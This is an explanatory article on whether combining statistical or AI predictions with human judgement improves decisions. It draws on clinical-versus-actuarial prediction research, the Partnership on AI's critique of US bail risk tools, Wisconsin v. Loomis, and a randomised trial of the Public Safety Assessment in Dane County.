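# Does combining machine predictions with human judgement improve decisions?

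## What it means for a person and a machine to decide better together

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine supplies a prediction or recommendation about a case and a person makes the final decision. Courts, hospitals, employers and child-protection agencies use it. The machine may be a large neural network that reads X-rays or a points table short enough to print on a card. Either way, the two questions are whether the person decides better with the machine's output than without it, and whether the two together decide better than the machine alone.

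Soon after police arrest a man for theft, a judge holds a bail hearing to decide whether he may go home until his trial or must wait in jail. In many US courts, the judge also has the output of a risk assessment tool, a statistical formula that scores how likely a person is to, for example, miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge reads the score, hears the lawyers, looks at the man and decides.

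The court could make that decision in three ways. The judge could decide without any score (the human alone). The court could release everyone below a certain score and detain everyone above it (the machine alone). Or the judge could read the score and then decide (the assisted human). A study has to measure all three on comparable cases to answer both questions, but many leave out the machine alone.

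### Augmentation and synergy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two possible improvements. Augmentation means that the assisted human does better than the human alone. Synergy means that the assisted human does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call synergy "complementarity" and define it formally. In slightly simplified notation, let L_H, L_M and L_HM be the errors of the human, the machine and the assisted human on the same set of cases. Synergy requires L_HM < min(L_H, L_M), while augmentation requires only L_HM < L_H, so a study can easily find augmentation without synergy.

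Suppose that judges alone make the right call in 60 cases out of 100, that the tool alone would make it in 75, and that judges who have seen the score make it in 70. The score has helped the judges a good deal, and a press release could truthfully report a gain of ten points. The court would still have done better, on this measure, to follow the score every time. (Real bail data are messier, because nobody can observe whether a detained man would have come back to court.)

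The table shows these invented figures beside two real results that Vaccaro and colleagues quote from one earlier experiment. That experiment used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each task.

| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Assisted human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions (invented) | 60% | 75% | 70% | Augmentation only |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
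| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Synergy |

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with a machine did better than people alone (augmentation) but did not outperform the better of the two working alone (synergy). People were poor at spotting fake reviews and good at telling birds apart. The researchers hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

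Which baseline matters depends on whether the machine could acceptably do the job alone. If the law requires a judge to decide on bail, the practical question is augmentation, or whether the judge does better with the machine's score than without it. The same holds where ethics or safety rules out full automation. No such constraint applies to filtering fake hotel reviews, so a website that pays people to work with the machine is wasting its money if accuracy falls from 73% to 69%. Most people who hear that humans and AI work well together probably have synergy in mind, meaning that the combination does better than either alone. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, one would otherwise simply use the better of the two.

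The machine's accuracy on its own is worth knowing even where a human must decide. The gap between it and the assisted human's accuracy is the accuracy lost by leaving the final decision to a person, which is five cases in every hundred in the invented example. A legislature might find that loss acceptable, but it ought to know how large it is.

### The older debate about formulas and experts

Psychologists and sociologists were making these comparisons long before modern AI. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Grove and Meehl believe it was the earliest of its kind (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996). For each of 3,000 parolees, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the man's crime, age and earlier offences, pointed towards success or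 failure on parole. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts, which were slightly more accurate than the tally when they predicted success and much less accurate when they predicted failure. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which contains extracts from the book that made the subject famous, two of the psychiatrists were right in 30% and 51% of their predictions of failure, against 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists had also set aside some cases as doubtful, while the tally covered every man.

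Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote that book. He called it clinical prediction when a person combines the facts in their head, and statistical prediction when a formula or table combines them. (Later writers also call the second kind "actuarial" or "mechanical".) The distinction depends only on how the facts are combined, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient. Meehl found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria were. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more so. He was careful not to generalize too far, because nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

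Decades of further research produced similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Many of the remaining studies were close to a tie. In a preview of the same analysis, Grove and Meehl counted only eight studies that clearly favoured the clinician, and found nothing obvious in common among them. They also thought it fair to count ties as wins for the formula, because formulas are usually cheaper.

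These results are worse for the experts than they first appear, because in most of the 136 studies the clinicians saw everything that went into the formula and other material too. The formula never had more information than they did. What a person knows about a case that the machine does not is called private information, and it is the main reason to expect a human to add anything. A study of University of Minnesota freshmen that Meehl described shows how little this could help. A clerk predicted grades from two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score. Counsellors had the same two numbers plus interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions correlated with the men's grades at 0.35, against 0.45 for the equation, and with the women's at 0.69, against 0.70.

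*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a follow-up of prisoners released on parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s. The parole board classed about a quarter of them as failures within a year. Interviewers had met the prisoners and read their files, and the board followed their final recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Yet none of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of the outcomes; the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula based on three facts, the type of offence, the number of convictions and breaches of prison rules, reached 0.22, which is weak but still better than the interviewers' ratings.

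An expert's private information sometimes improves predictions. In a hospital study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, a specialist who had examined the patients made better predictions than APACHE-II, a score for intensive-care patients. They reply that the doctor may have noticed something at the bedside that a better formula could include, and they add that a later version of the score, APACHE-III, did outperform such judgement. They also mention a study of business forecasting that recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because the managers knew things that were not in the model. So the evidence against experts is strongest when the expert and the formula use the same facts, and weaker when the expert has a good source of their own.

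### Putting the two together

Most of this research compared the human alone with the machine alone, but some studies tested the assisted human from the beginning. In one that Meehl reported, 14 counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the difference was of borderline significance. Yet poor forecasters caught up with good ones once they could use the formula's table. In present-day terms, the weaker counsellors showed augmentation, but there was no synergy between counsellor and formula.

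In the few other such tests that Dawes and colleagues knew of, people who tried to improve on a formula's output did worse than the formula. In one experiment, researchers asked people to pick the winners of past awards for most valuable player in baseball and told them, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won in 70% of these cases. Always following this rule would have given 14 right answers. Both experts and novices averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues note that researchers had studied only a small number of settings, and a baseball quiz is very different from a decision in court.

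A 1966 review by Jack Sawyer supported the opposite arrangement, in which a person's judgements go into a formula. Sawyer separated collecting information from combining it, and found that formulas combined it better whether it came from people or tests. This suggested that clinicians could contribute most by rating what tests cannot measure and letting a formula combine the information. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) makes the same case with a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived. A regression formula did predict survival from the doctors' codings, which showed that they had seen what mattered on the slides but could not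 combine it themselves.

A formula that uses human ratings in this way also combines person and machine, and it counts as synergy if it beats both the person's overall judgement and the best formula without the ratings. However, it takes the final decision away from the person, which a court or hospital may be unwilling to do.

### The broken leg

When a person has the final say, they will sometimes disagree with the formula. Practitioners often told Grove and Meehl that the controversy over the two methods was needless because they used both. Grove and Meehl replied that if an equation predicts a dental school applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts he will do poorly, the school cannot both admit and reject him. A person's decision to go against the machine's recommendation is called an override. In practice, any policy of using both methods has to cover when overrides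 are allowed.

Meehl made the classic argument for letting people overrule a formula, using a 1957 example reprinted in the textbook chapter *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction*. A sociologist has an equation that gives a probability of 0.90 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are rare, and there were none among the 750 people whose records the sociologist used to build and check it. But people don't need data on cinema-goers with broken legs to know that the injury makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

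This override is safe because the fact is certain, since a doctor has seen the leg, and its effect on the outcome is nearly certain. A judge may occasionally have equally good evidence, such as hospital papers showing that a defendant with a high risk of flight cannot walk. More often the judge has weaker evidence, such as an impression that the defendant was sincere or the fact that his mother came to the hearing. Such evidence may tell the judge something, but it is unclear how much, and the formula's score may already reflect part of it.

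Meehl and those who followed him warned that people too often think they have found a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that justifies overriding the formula. According to *Clinical Judgment Versus Algorithmic Prediction*, people treat their disagreement with the formula alone as a sign that the case is exceptional, and when they then change its answer, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

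Dawes tested this on his own colleagues. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants its admissions committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before the department adopted the cut-off, Dawes told the committee it was already in force, but included some applicants who fell below it and seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission. For every weak applicant with a special strength, there was a stronger applicant with a comparable one. The test could not measure how well the applicants below the cut-off would have done as students.

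Bad overrides also have a statistical explanation. Researchers have split expert judgements into random inconsistency, a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, and a steady remainder that presumably holds the expert's intuition. Dawes and colleagues report that only the part a weighted sum can reproduce correlated with what later happened. If the remainder carries no information, corrections based on it cannot help. However, this finding comes from tasks in which the experts worked from facts that researchers could code. It is evidence against hunches about familiar facts, but not against overrides based on a real broken leg, which lies outside those facts.

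### Automation bias and underreliance

A person using machine predictions can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. Underreliance is giving the output less weight than its accuracy justifies. The same person can make both errors in a single morning. A judge with forty cases to hear may accept an incorrect low risk score because nothing in the file stands out, and an hour later dismiss a correct high score because the defendant speaks well.

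The frequency of overrides is therefore a poor measure of their quality. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two judges each override it 20 times. One overrides it in exactly the 20 cases where it is wrong, and gets all 100 right. The other's overrides are unrelated to the tool's errors, so on average 16 of them spoil a right answer and four correct a wrong one. That judge averages 68 right answers, fewer than the tool alone, after accepting 16 wrong answers and rejecting 16 right ones.

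The first judge shows what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following the machine's prediction when it is right and the judge is wrong, and ignoring it when the judge is right and the prediction is wrong. Ferrario and colleagues observe that measures of this kind require the true answer, and that anyone who had it would not need the machine. Nobody can therefore check whether reliance is appropriate at the moment of decision.

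### Outcomes other than accuracy

Synergy is a relative standard, so a pair can meet it and still perform badly. A person who is right 40% of the time and a machine that is right 45% of the time achieve synergy if they are right 50% of the time together. Synergy is also an average over all cases. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a combination can become more accurate overall while the gap in error rates between groups of people widens. A bail court, for example, could make fewer mistakes in total but more about one group of defendants. Assessing fairness therefore requires looking at each group separately.

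Whether combining human and machine judgement is better can also depend on cost. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost the taxpayer at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Human judgement assisted by a machine may cost even more, because someone has to read the machine's output, check it and settle disagreements. A gain of half a percentage point may not be worth twenty minutes of a doctor's time on every patient.

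It also matters whether a decision is legitimate, meaning that the people subject to it can accept it as properly made. When the Oregon department published its admissions formula and the chances of admission at each score, some people called the procedure dehumanising. The professors thought it was more honest than taking a fee from applicants who had no hope of admission. Defendants might likewise want a judge who listens to them, even if that judge is somewhat less accurate, but they might also prefer a published rule to a judge's unexplained impression.

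The usual reason for keeping a person involved is accountability. At a bail hearing, the judge signs the order and answers for it. That accountability is worth most when the judge has weighed the risk score against the facts of the case. A judge who simply follows the score is still formally responsible, but whoever chose the formula and its cut-offs has in effect made the decision, and the defendant cannot cross-examine them at the hearing.

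## The Partnership on AI's criticism of bail risk tools

By 2019 many AI researchers thought that US courts had adopted risk scores too quickly. The Partnership on AI collected their reasons in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published that April. The Partnership is a nonprofit that Amazon, Google, Facebook and other technology companies set up in 2016. It had more than 80 members when the report came out. According to VentureBeat, more than half were nonprofits, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Amnesty International.

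California's Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), enacted in 2018, prompted the work. It would have abolished cash bail, under which defendants pay to go home before trial and those who cannot pay stay in jail, and required courts to use risk assessment tools instead. Congress had also just passed the First Step Act, which required the Attorney General to develop a risk tool for federal prisoners. Legislatures were making the tools compulsory before there were agreed standards for them.

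### From a criminal record to a risk band

A typical bail tool has 7 to 14 items, mostly about a person's criminal history and past court attendance (Policy Research Associates, 2024). Each answer earns points, and the total corresponds to an estimated likelihood that the person will miss court or be arrested again.

To set the points for the federal courts' tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), for example, developers searched the records of about 200,000 defendants whom federal judges had released before trial for facts that went with later trouble. They kept 11, which are listed in *The Re-validation of the Federal Pretrial Services Risk Assessment (PTRA)* (Cadigan, Johnson and Lowenkamp, 2012). These include felony convictions, earlier missed court dates, the current charge, age, employment, drug use and home ownership. The more closely a fact went with trouble, the more points it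 carries.

Totals run from 0 to 15, and the developers divided them into five risk bands, partly by judging from the data where the breaks fell. A defendant with 8 points is in band three and a defendant with 9 is in band four. The judge may see only the band, and would then see a difference between these two defendants but none between defendants with 0 and 4 points.

### What the Partnership concluded

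The Partnership on AI concluded that courts should not use bail risk tools alone to detain anyone or to keep anyone in detention, and that a person who might go to jail should first have a prompt individual hearing. But it thought that letting a tool release some defendants automatically might be reasonable, because the United States jails so many people.

The Partnership also drew up ten requirements for any tool that courts use, and believed that no existing tool would meet them all. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), it recommended that policymakers either stop using the tools for decisions to incarcerate or find ways to meet the requirements.

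Three of the ten requirements concern data and statistics. A tool's training data must measure what the court wants to know, its developers must measure and reduce bias, and it must not combine predictions of different outcomes in one score. The data requirement is the hardest to meet. Courts want to predict crime, but their records show arrests, and police arrest black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates. Records of missed court dates likewise don't distinguish a defendant who fled the state from one whose bus did not come.

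The requirement for separate predictions is more open to dispute. The PTRA gives one score for missed court dates, new arrests and revocations (when a judge withdraws a defendant's release). Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, in *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (2018), found that this score predicted each outcome reasonably well, and argued that its simplicity was an advantage. This finding answers the statistical objection better than the practical one. A text message reminder may be enough for someone likely to forget a court date, but it will do little about someone likely to commit a robbery, and a judge cannot tell from one combined score which risk a defendant poses.

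Another four requirements deal with how the tools are governed. Public officials must choose the cut-offs between low, medium and high risk, because those choices determine how many people go to jail. Researchers must be able to examine the tool and its data, defendants must be able to see and contest how a court arrived at their score, and independent reviewers must keep checking the tool after a court adopts it. The remaining three concern the people who use the scores.

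The report is a statement of expert opinion. The Partnership's staff consulted specialists, read existing research and took suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations, but ran no experiment. They wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the experts thought the tools were not ready for use in decisions to detain people without an individual hearing. On a web page of the same title, Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group, wrote that its members agreed on the requirements but not on whether courts could ever properly use such tools. The report is therefore good evidence of what AI specialists thought in 2019, but much weaker evidence of how judges respond to risk scores.

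### The people who use the scores

The Partnership on AI wanted judges, lawyers, clerks and defendants to be able to understand both a prediction and how the tool reached it. Developers can keep a complex model and add a separate explanation of which facts raised the score and by how much. This was partly meant to make decisions more consistent, since two judges who interpret the same score differently will treat similar defendants differently.

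The Partnership also wanted every prediction to come with a measure of its uncertainty. If a tool gives a defendant a 60% chance of reoffending, its developers may be confident that the true figure lies between 55% and 65%, or only that it lies between 30% and 90%. They can estimate this range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the original data, rebuilding the formula on each, and seeing how much the predictions for the same person vary. The tool could then report, for example, that the person's risk is 80% likely to lie between 20% and 50%.

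It is less clear how a judge should use such a range. With nothing else to go on, the best estimate is 60% whether the range is narrow or wide. The range matters when the judge has other evidence about how people like this defendant behave, such as long experience of the local court, because that evidence should change the judge's estimate more when the range is wide. The Partnership acknowledged that the best way to display uncertainty was an open problem, and suggested studying whether error bands make judges more or less inclined to overrule a prediction.

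Training was the third requirement in this group. Clerks need it to enter the facts correctly. Judges and lawyers need to learn what the risk categories mean, how often the tool is wrong and how a defendant can challenge a score. The Partnership asked for more research on which kinds of training help. (Experiments on explanations, confidence displays and training come later, with the research on automation bias.)

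The Partnership presented all three requirements as protection against automation bias, which it blamed on people treating information from machines as inherently trustworthy. In a footnote it mentioned the opposite error, underreliance. The sociologist Angèle Christin had studied people who work with risk tools and found that they often kept the scores from influencing their judgement. A former prosecutor told her, "I didn't put much stock in it".

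The footnote may deserve more weight than the Partnership gave it. Federal pretrial officers were slow to accept the PTRA. Cohen and colleagues report that as late as 2014, officers completed only half of the assessments before the judge's first decision to release or detain, so the other scores came too late to bias that decision. Cadigan and colleagues write that the courts had introduced the tool without involving judges, which made acceptance harder. Officers who used it recommended release more often, but the researchers had not yet found any effect on how many people judges released.

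Staff can also resist a tool without openly disagreeing with it. The Partnership on AI described "criteria tinkering", in which court clerks alter the inputs until the tool gives the score they think a defendant should have. Because this override leaves no record, the judge sees what looks like a machine's prediction, and a researcher who later compares scores with outcomes will attribute the accuracy or error of a clerk's opinion to the formula.

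### The warning in Wisconsin v. Loomis

Courts had already tried to remedy over-trust with a written warning, which comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a case about sentencing rather than bail. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker kept its formula secret, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing among other things that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula and that he had a right to an individual sentence.

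The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must carry a warning that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

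Loomis lost partly because the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. That may be a sound legal safeguard, but a score that never changes a sentence can neither worsen nor improve the judge's decisions. The court did have more useful roles in mind, such as identifying low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. It also cited guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases.

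The Partnership on AI called the warning an important first step but insufficient. It argued that judges who see the same lengthy text at the top of every report may stop noticing it, which is plausible, though the Partnership offered no data. Its stronger objection was that the text does not explain how to interpret a score. A judge who reads that some studies have "raised questions" about a tool learns that the score deserves less trust, but not how much less. The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that the limits would work even on an attentive judge. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, he pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely.

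### What "highest risk" means

In its most concrete example, the Partnership on AI reported that only 35% of defendants in the PTRA's top risk band, band five of five, missed court or had a new arrest before trial. From the band's name, a judge might assume that the five bands divide the range from 0% to 100% equally, so that band five means a risk of more than 80%.

Even that figure is probably too high for what it describes. It closely matches the rate Cohen and colleagues found among 85,369 released defendants when they also counted revocations, some of which were for breaking a condition of release rather than for a new arrest. The table compares the Partnership's guess at how people read the bands with the rates in that study.

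| PTRA band (points) | Likely reading | Missed court, new arrest or revocation | Missed court or new arrest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (0–4) | 0–20% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Two (5–6) | 21–40% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| Three (7–8) | 41–60% | 19.9% | 10.6% |
| Four (9–10) | 61–80% | 29.1% | 15.6% |
| Five (11 or more) | 81–100% | 36.1% | 19.8% |

When revocations are not counted as failures, about four out of five people in the top band came to court and had no new arrest, and 2.9% were arrested for a new violent offence. In the smaller sample that Cadigan and colleagues studied, the top band's failure rate was 31.5% with revocations and 11.6% without them. The correction therefore strengthens the Partnership's point, because the gap between the label and the risk is wider than the Partnership said.

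These rates cover only people whom judges released. About half of the defendants with PTRA scores in the larger study were left out because they were not released, and nobody knows what they would have done. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If judges detained the most dangerous people in band five, the rate for the whole band would be higher than 19.8%. Supervision may also have kept some of those released out of trouble. Cadigan and colleagues considered this as one explanation for why band five did no worse than band four on missed court and new arrests. Correcting for either effect would probably not bring the figure near 80%.

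Misreading of this kind could lead judges to make worse decisions with the tool than without it, even if the tool ranks defendants perfectly. A judge who would have guessed a 25% risk might see "band five", take it to mean a risk of 80% or more, and detain someone who would have come to court. However, the Partnership conjectured that people read the bands this way but did not ask any judges. A court could easily address the problem by printing the percentage next to the band.

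### Four standards of comparison

People who disagree about bail tools are often comparing them with different things. The Partnership on AI distinguished four baselines:

- **A:** Is the tool absolutely fair?
- **B:** Is it as fair as the available data allow?
- **C:** Is it better than the current process and the people who now decide?
- **D:** Is it better than other possible reforms?

The Partnership thought that no system was likely to pass A, and that B depends on the definition of fairness. Several reasonable definitions conflict. For example, a tool can be designed so that a 60% score means a 60% risk for every racial group, or so that harmless people in every group are equally likely to get a high score. When recorded rearrest rates differ between groups, it generally cannot do both.

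Baseline C is close to the test for augmentation if "the tool" means judges who use it rather than the formula alone. The Partnership accepted C where the law requires a court to buy a tool. Otherwise it preferred D, because another reform might achieve the same goals more cheaply, more easily or with less risk to civil rights. It noted that reminding people of their court dates makes them more likely to come. It also quoted a Human Rights Watch proposal that police should order people accused of minor offences to appear in court instead of arresting them.

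In an invented example, 20 in 100 released defendants miss court, a risk score would help judges bring this down to 18, and text messages would bring it down to 12. The score passes baseline C but fails D. Failing D is a good argument against a legislature that treats risk scores as the only alternative to cash bail, but a weaker one against a court that could have both, since a judge who uses scores can also send reminders. Baseline D also requires more evidence than C, because it requires measuring the effects of the rival reforms as well as those of the tool.

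### Replies from supporters and opponents

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), replied within days. The PSA is a widely used bail tool that scores the risks of missed court dates, new crime and new violent crime from a person's age and criminal history. *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with the Partnership's principles and defended "validated, evidence-based" tools. It argued that existing practices such as bail schedules, which set a bail amount for each offence, are unfair and harm communities of color most, and that data-based tools aim to reduce racial bias. It added that Arnold Ventures had published the PSA's formula, paid for research, and stressed training and judges' discretion.

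This was a good answer on openness, since anyone can check the PSA's arithmetic, which Loomis could not do with COMPAS. It did not address the Partnership's view that no existing tool met all ten requirements. "Validated" also means less than it seems to. Researchers usually validate a tool by calculating how often a defendant who got into trouble has a higher score than one who did not. Pure chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Cohen and colleagues found 0.71 for the PTRA when they counted all violations. That result covers only the tool's predictions and does not show that judges who see the score decide better.

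Cadigan and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which a court's use of a risk tool increased releases by 12 percent with no appreciable rise in missed court dates or new arrests. This is the kind of result needed for baseline C. But the study concerned one early tool, and the randomised trials of the PSA, described in the next section, came after the Partnership's report.

Many civil-rights groups rejected the tools altogether. The Partnership on AI cited a shared statement in which 115 civil-rights and technology policy organisations argued that a court should detain someone before trial only after a hearing on the evidence. Some of the Partnership's own members thought this would hold however accurate the tools became. One group of organisations, commenting on the rules for S.B. 10, argued that a score can show at most that a defendant resembles people in a higher-risk group, whereas the constitutional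 question is whether detention is the only way to protect the public or secure this particular person's return.

More accurate predictions would not resolve this objection, because it is about what the state must prove before it jails someone. Judges also reason from groups when they draw on their experience of other defendants to guess whether someone will flee. But a lawyer at a hearing can question the evidence and offer reasons why this defendant is unlike the others. The objection is strongest against using the machine alone. How strongly it applies to a judge assisted by the machine depends on whether arguments at the hearing can still change the judge's mind after the judge has seen the score.

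### Bail tools since 2019

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, paid for a campaign to put it to a referendum, and in November 2020 California's voters rejected it by about 56% to 44%. The ballot combined risk tools and the abolition of cash bail in a single question, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the tools.

Some earlier supporters also turned against bail risk tools. The Pretrial Justice Institute published the manual for Colorado's tool in 2013, but in 2020 it issued *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. Like the Partnership, it objected that the tools cannot distinguish a defendant who flees from one who misses an appointment.

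Courts kept using the tools despite the criticism. National figures are old, but one estimate from 2017 was that up to a quarter of US residents lived in places with a validated bail tool. Federal pretrial officers were still using the PTRA in 2024, while the share of federal defendants in detention continued to rise. Local courts were still testing their tools in 2025. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reported on the PSA in a South Dakota county. The tool's score for new arrests had fair validity there, but its score for missed court dates did not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Both scores predicted outcomes better for white defendants than for Native American defendants.

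## Two randomised trials of a bail score in Wisconsin and Utah

Courts that use a bail score may differ in other ways from courts that don't, so it is hard to isolate the score's effect by comparing them. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the same judges see the score in a random half of their cases. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab has run a series of such trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah.

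### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts, eight about the person's charges and record and one about age. It does not use race or gender. The points are the same everywhere the PSA is used. The table follows Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*.

| Fact | Missed court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or under) |
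| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour or felony conviction | 1 | 1 (2 if both) | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if more than once) | 1 (2 if more than once) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |

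The first two totals each convert to a score from 1 to 6. The third instead triggers a warning flag if it is four points or more.

Each court area then has its own rule for turning the scores into a recommendation. At the time of the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the rule recommended a signature bond if the scores for missed court and new crime were both below 5. A signature bond lets the person go home on a signed promise to return, without depositing any money. The rule recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or higher, and automatically for anyone with a violence flag, anyone charged with one of several serious violent offences, and anyone extradited from elsewhere.

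A hypothetical 22-year-old defendant faces a new charge that is not violent. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed one court date last year. His four points for missed court convert to a score of 4, and his seven points for new crime convert to a score of 5, so the recommendation is cash bail. If the police had arrested him just after his 23rd birthday, he would have had five points for new crime, which convert to a score of 4, and the recommendation would have been a signature bond.

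### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came next.

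In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family and years in the area, and prosecutors sometimes said more about the arrest or the person's record. Even without the printout, the judge sometimes knew some of the facts that go into the PSA. The trial therefore measured what the score adds to an ordinary hearing.

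The main analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,891 first arrests. The counts below come from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommendation | Score not shown (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
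| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 75.5% when the judge could, so the score had some influence. The judge still overrode it in about a quarter of cases. In 162 of these 232 overrides, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation, giving a signature bond instead of cash bail.

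The judge gave 705 signature bonds in each group. The score seems to have changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. To find out whether the score improved decisions, the researchers had to work out which decisions were mistakes.

### Selective labels

Ben-Michael and colleagues judge each decision by what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. By this standard, a judge makes a false negative error by releasing someone who is then arrested again, and a false positive error, or needless bail, by setting cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again without it.

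Researchers can count the false negatives from arrest records, but not the false positives, because they never see what a person who got cash bail would have done on a signature bond. A judge who set cash bail for everyone would therefore appear to make no mistakes. This problem, known as selective labels, also affected the failure rates for the federal tool.

One possible solution is to find similar people who got signature bonds and assume that the others would have behaved the same way. But the judge may have set bail because of something at the hearing that isn't in the researchers' data, in which case the two groups aren't really similar.

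Randomisation provides a better solution. Let G be the share of all defendants who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows G. But each of these people got either a signature bond, which was a correct release, or cash bail, which was needless. If C is the share of correct releases and N the share of needless bail, then in the two halves of the trial:

G = C_shown + N_shown

G = C_hidden + N_hidden

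G is the same in both lines, apart from chance variation, because the case number alone determined who went into which group. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

N_shown − N_hidden = C_hidden − C_shown

The right-hand side contains only correct releases, which researchers can count. They still don't know how much needless bail there was in either group, but they know how much the score changed it. Adding the change in false negatives, F, gives the change in the total error rate:

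(F_shown − F_hidden) + (C_hidden − C_shown)

Imai and colleagues published counts from a slightly earlier version of the data. Without the score, 52.4% of defendants got a signature bond and had no new arrest, and 22.4% got one and had a new arrest. With the score, the figures were 53.1% and 21.3%. If G is 70%, needless bail was 17.6% without the score and 16.9% with it. If G is 65%, the figures are 12.6% and 11.9%, which is also a difference of 0.7 points. False negatives fell by about one point, so the total error rate was a little under two points lower with the score. The margin of error is about seven points in either direction, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

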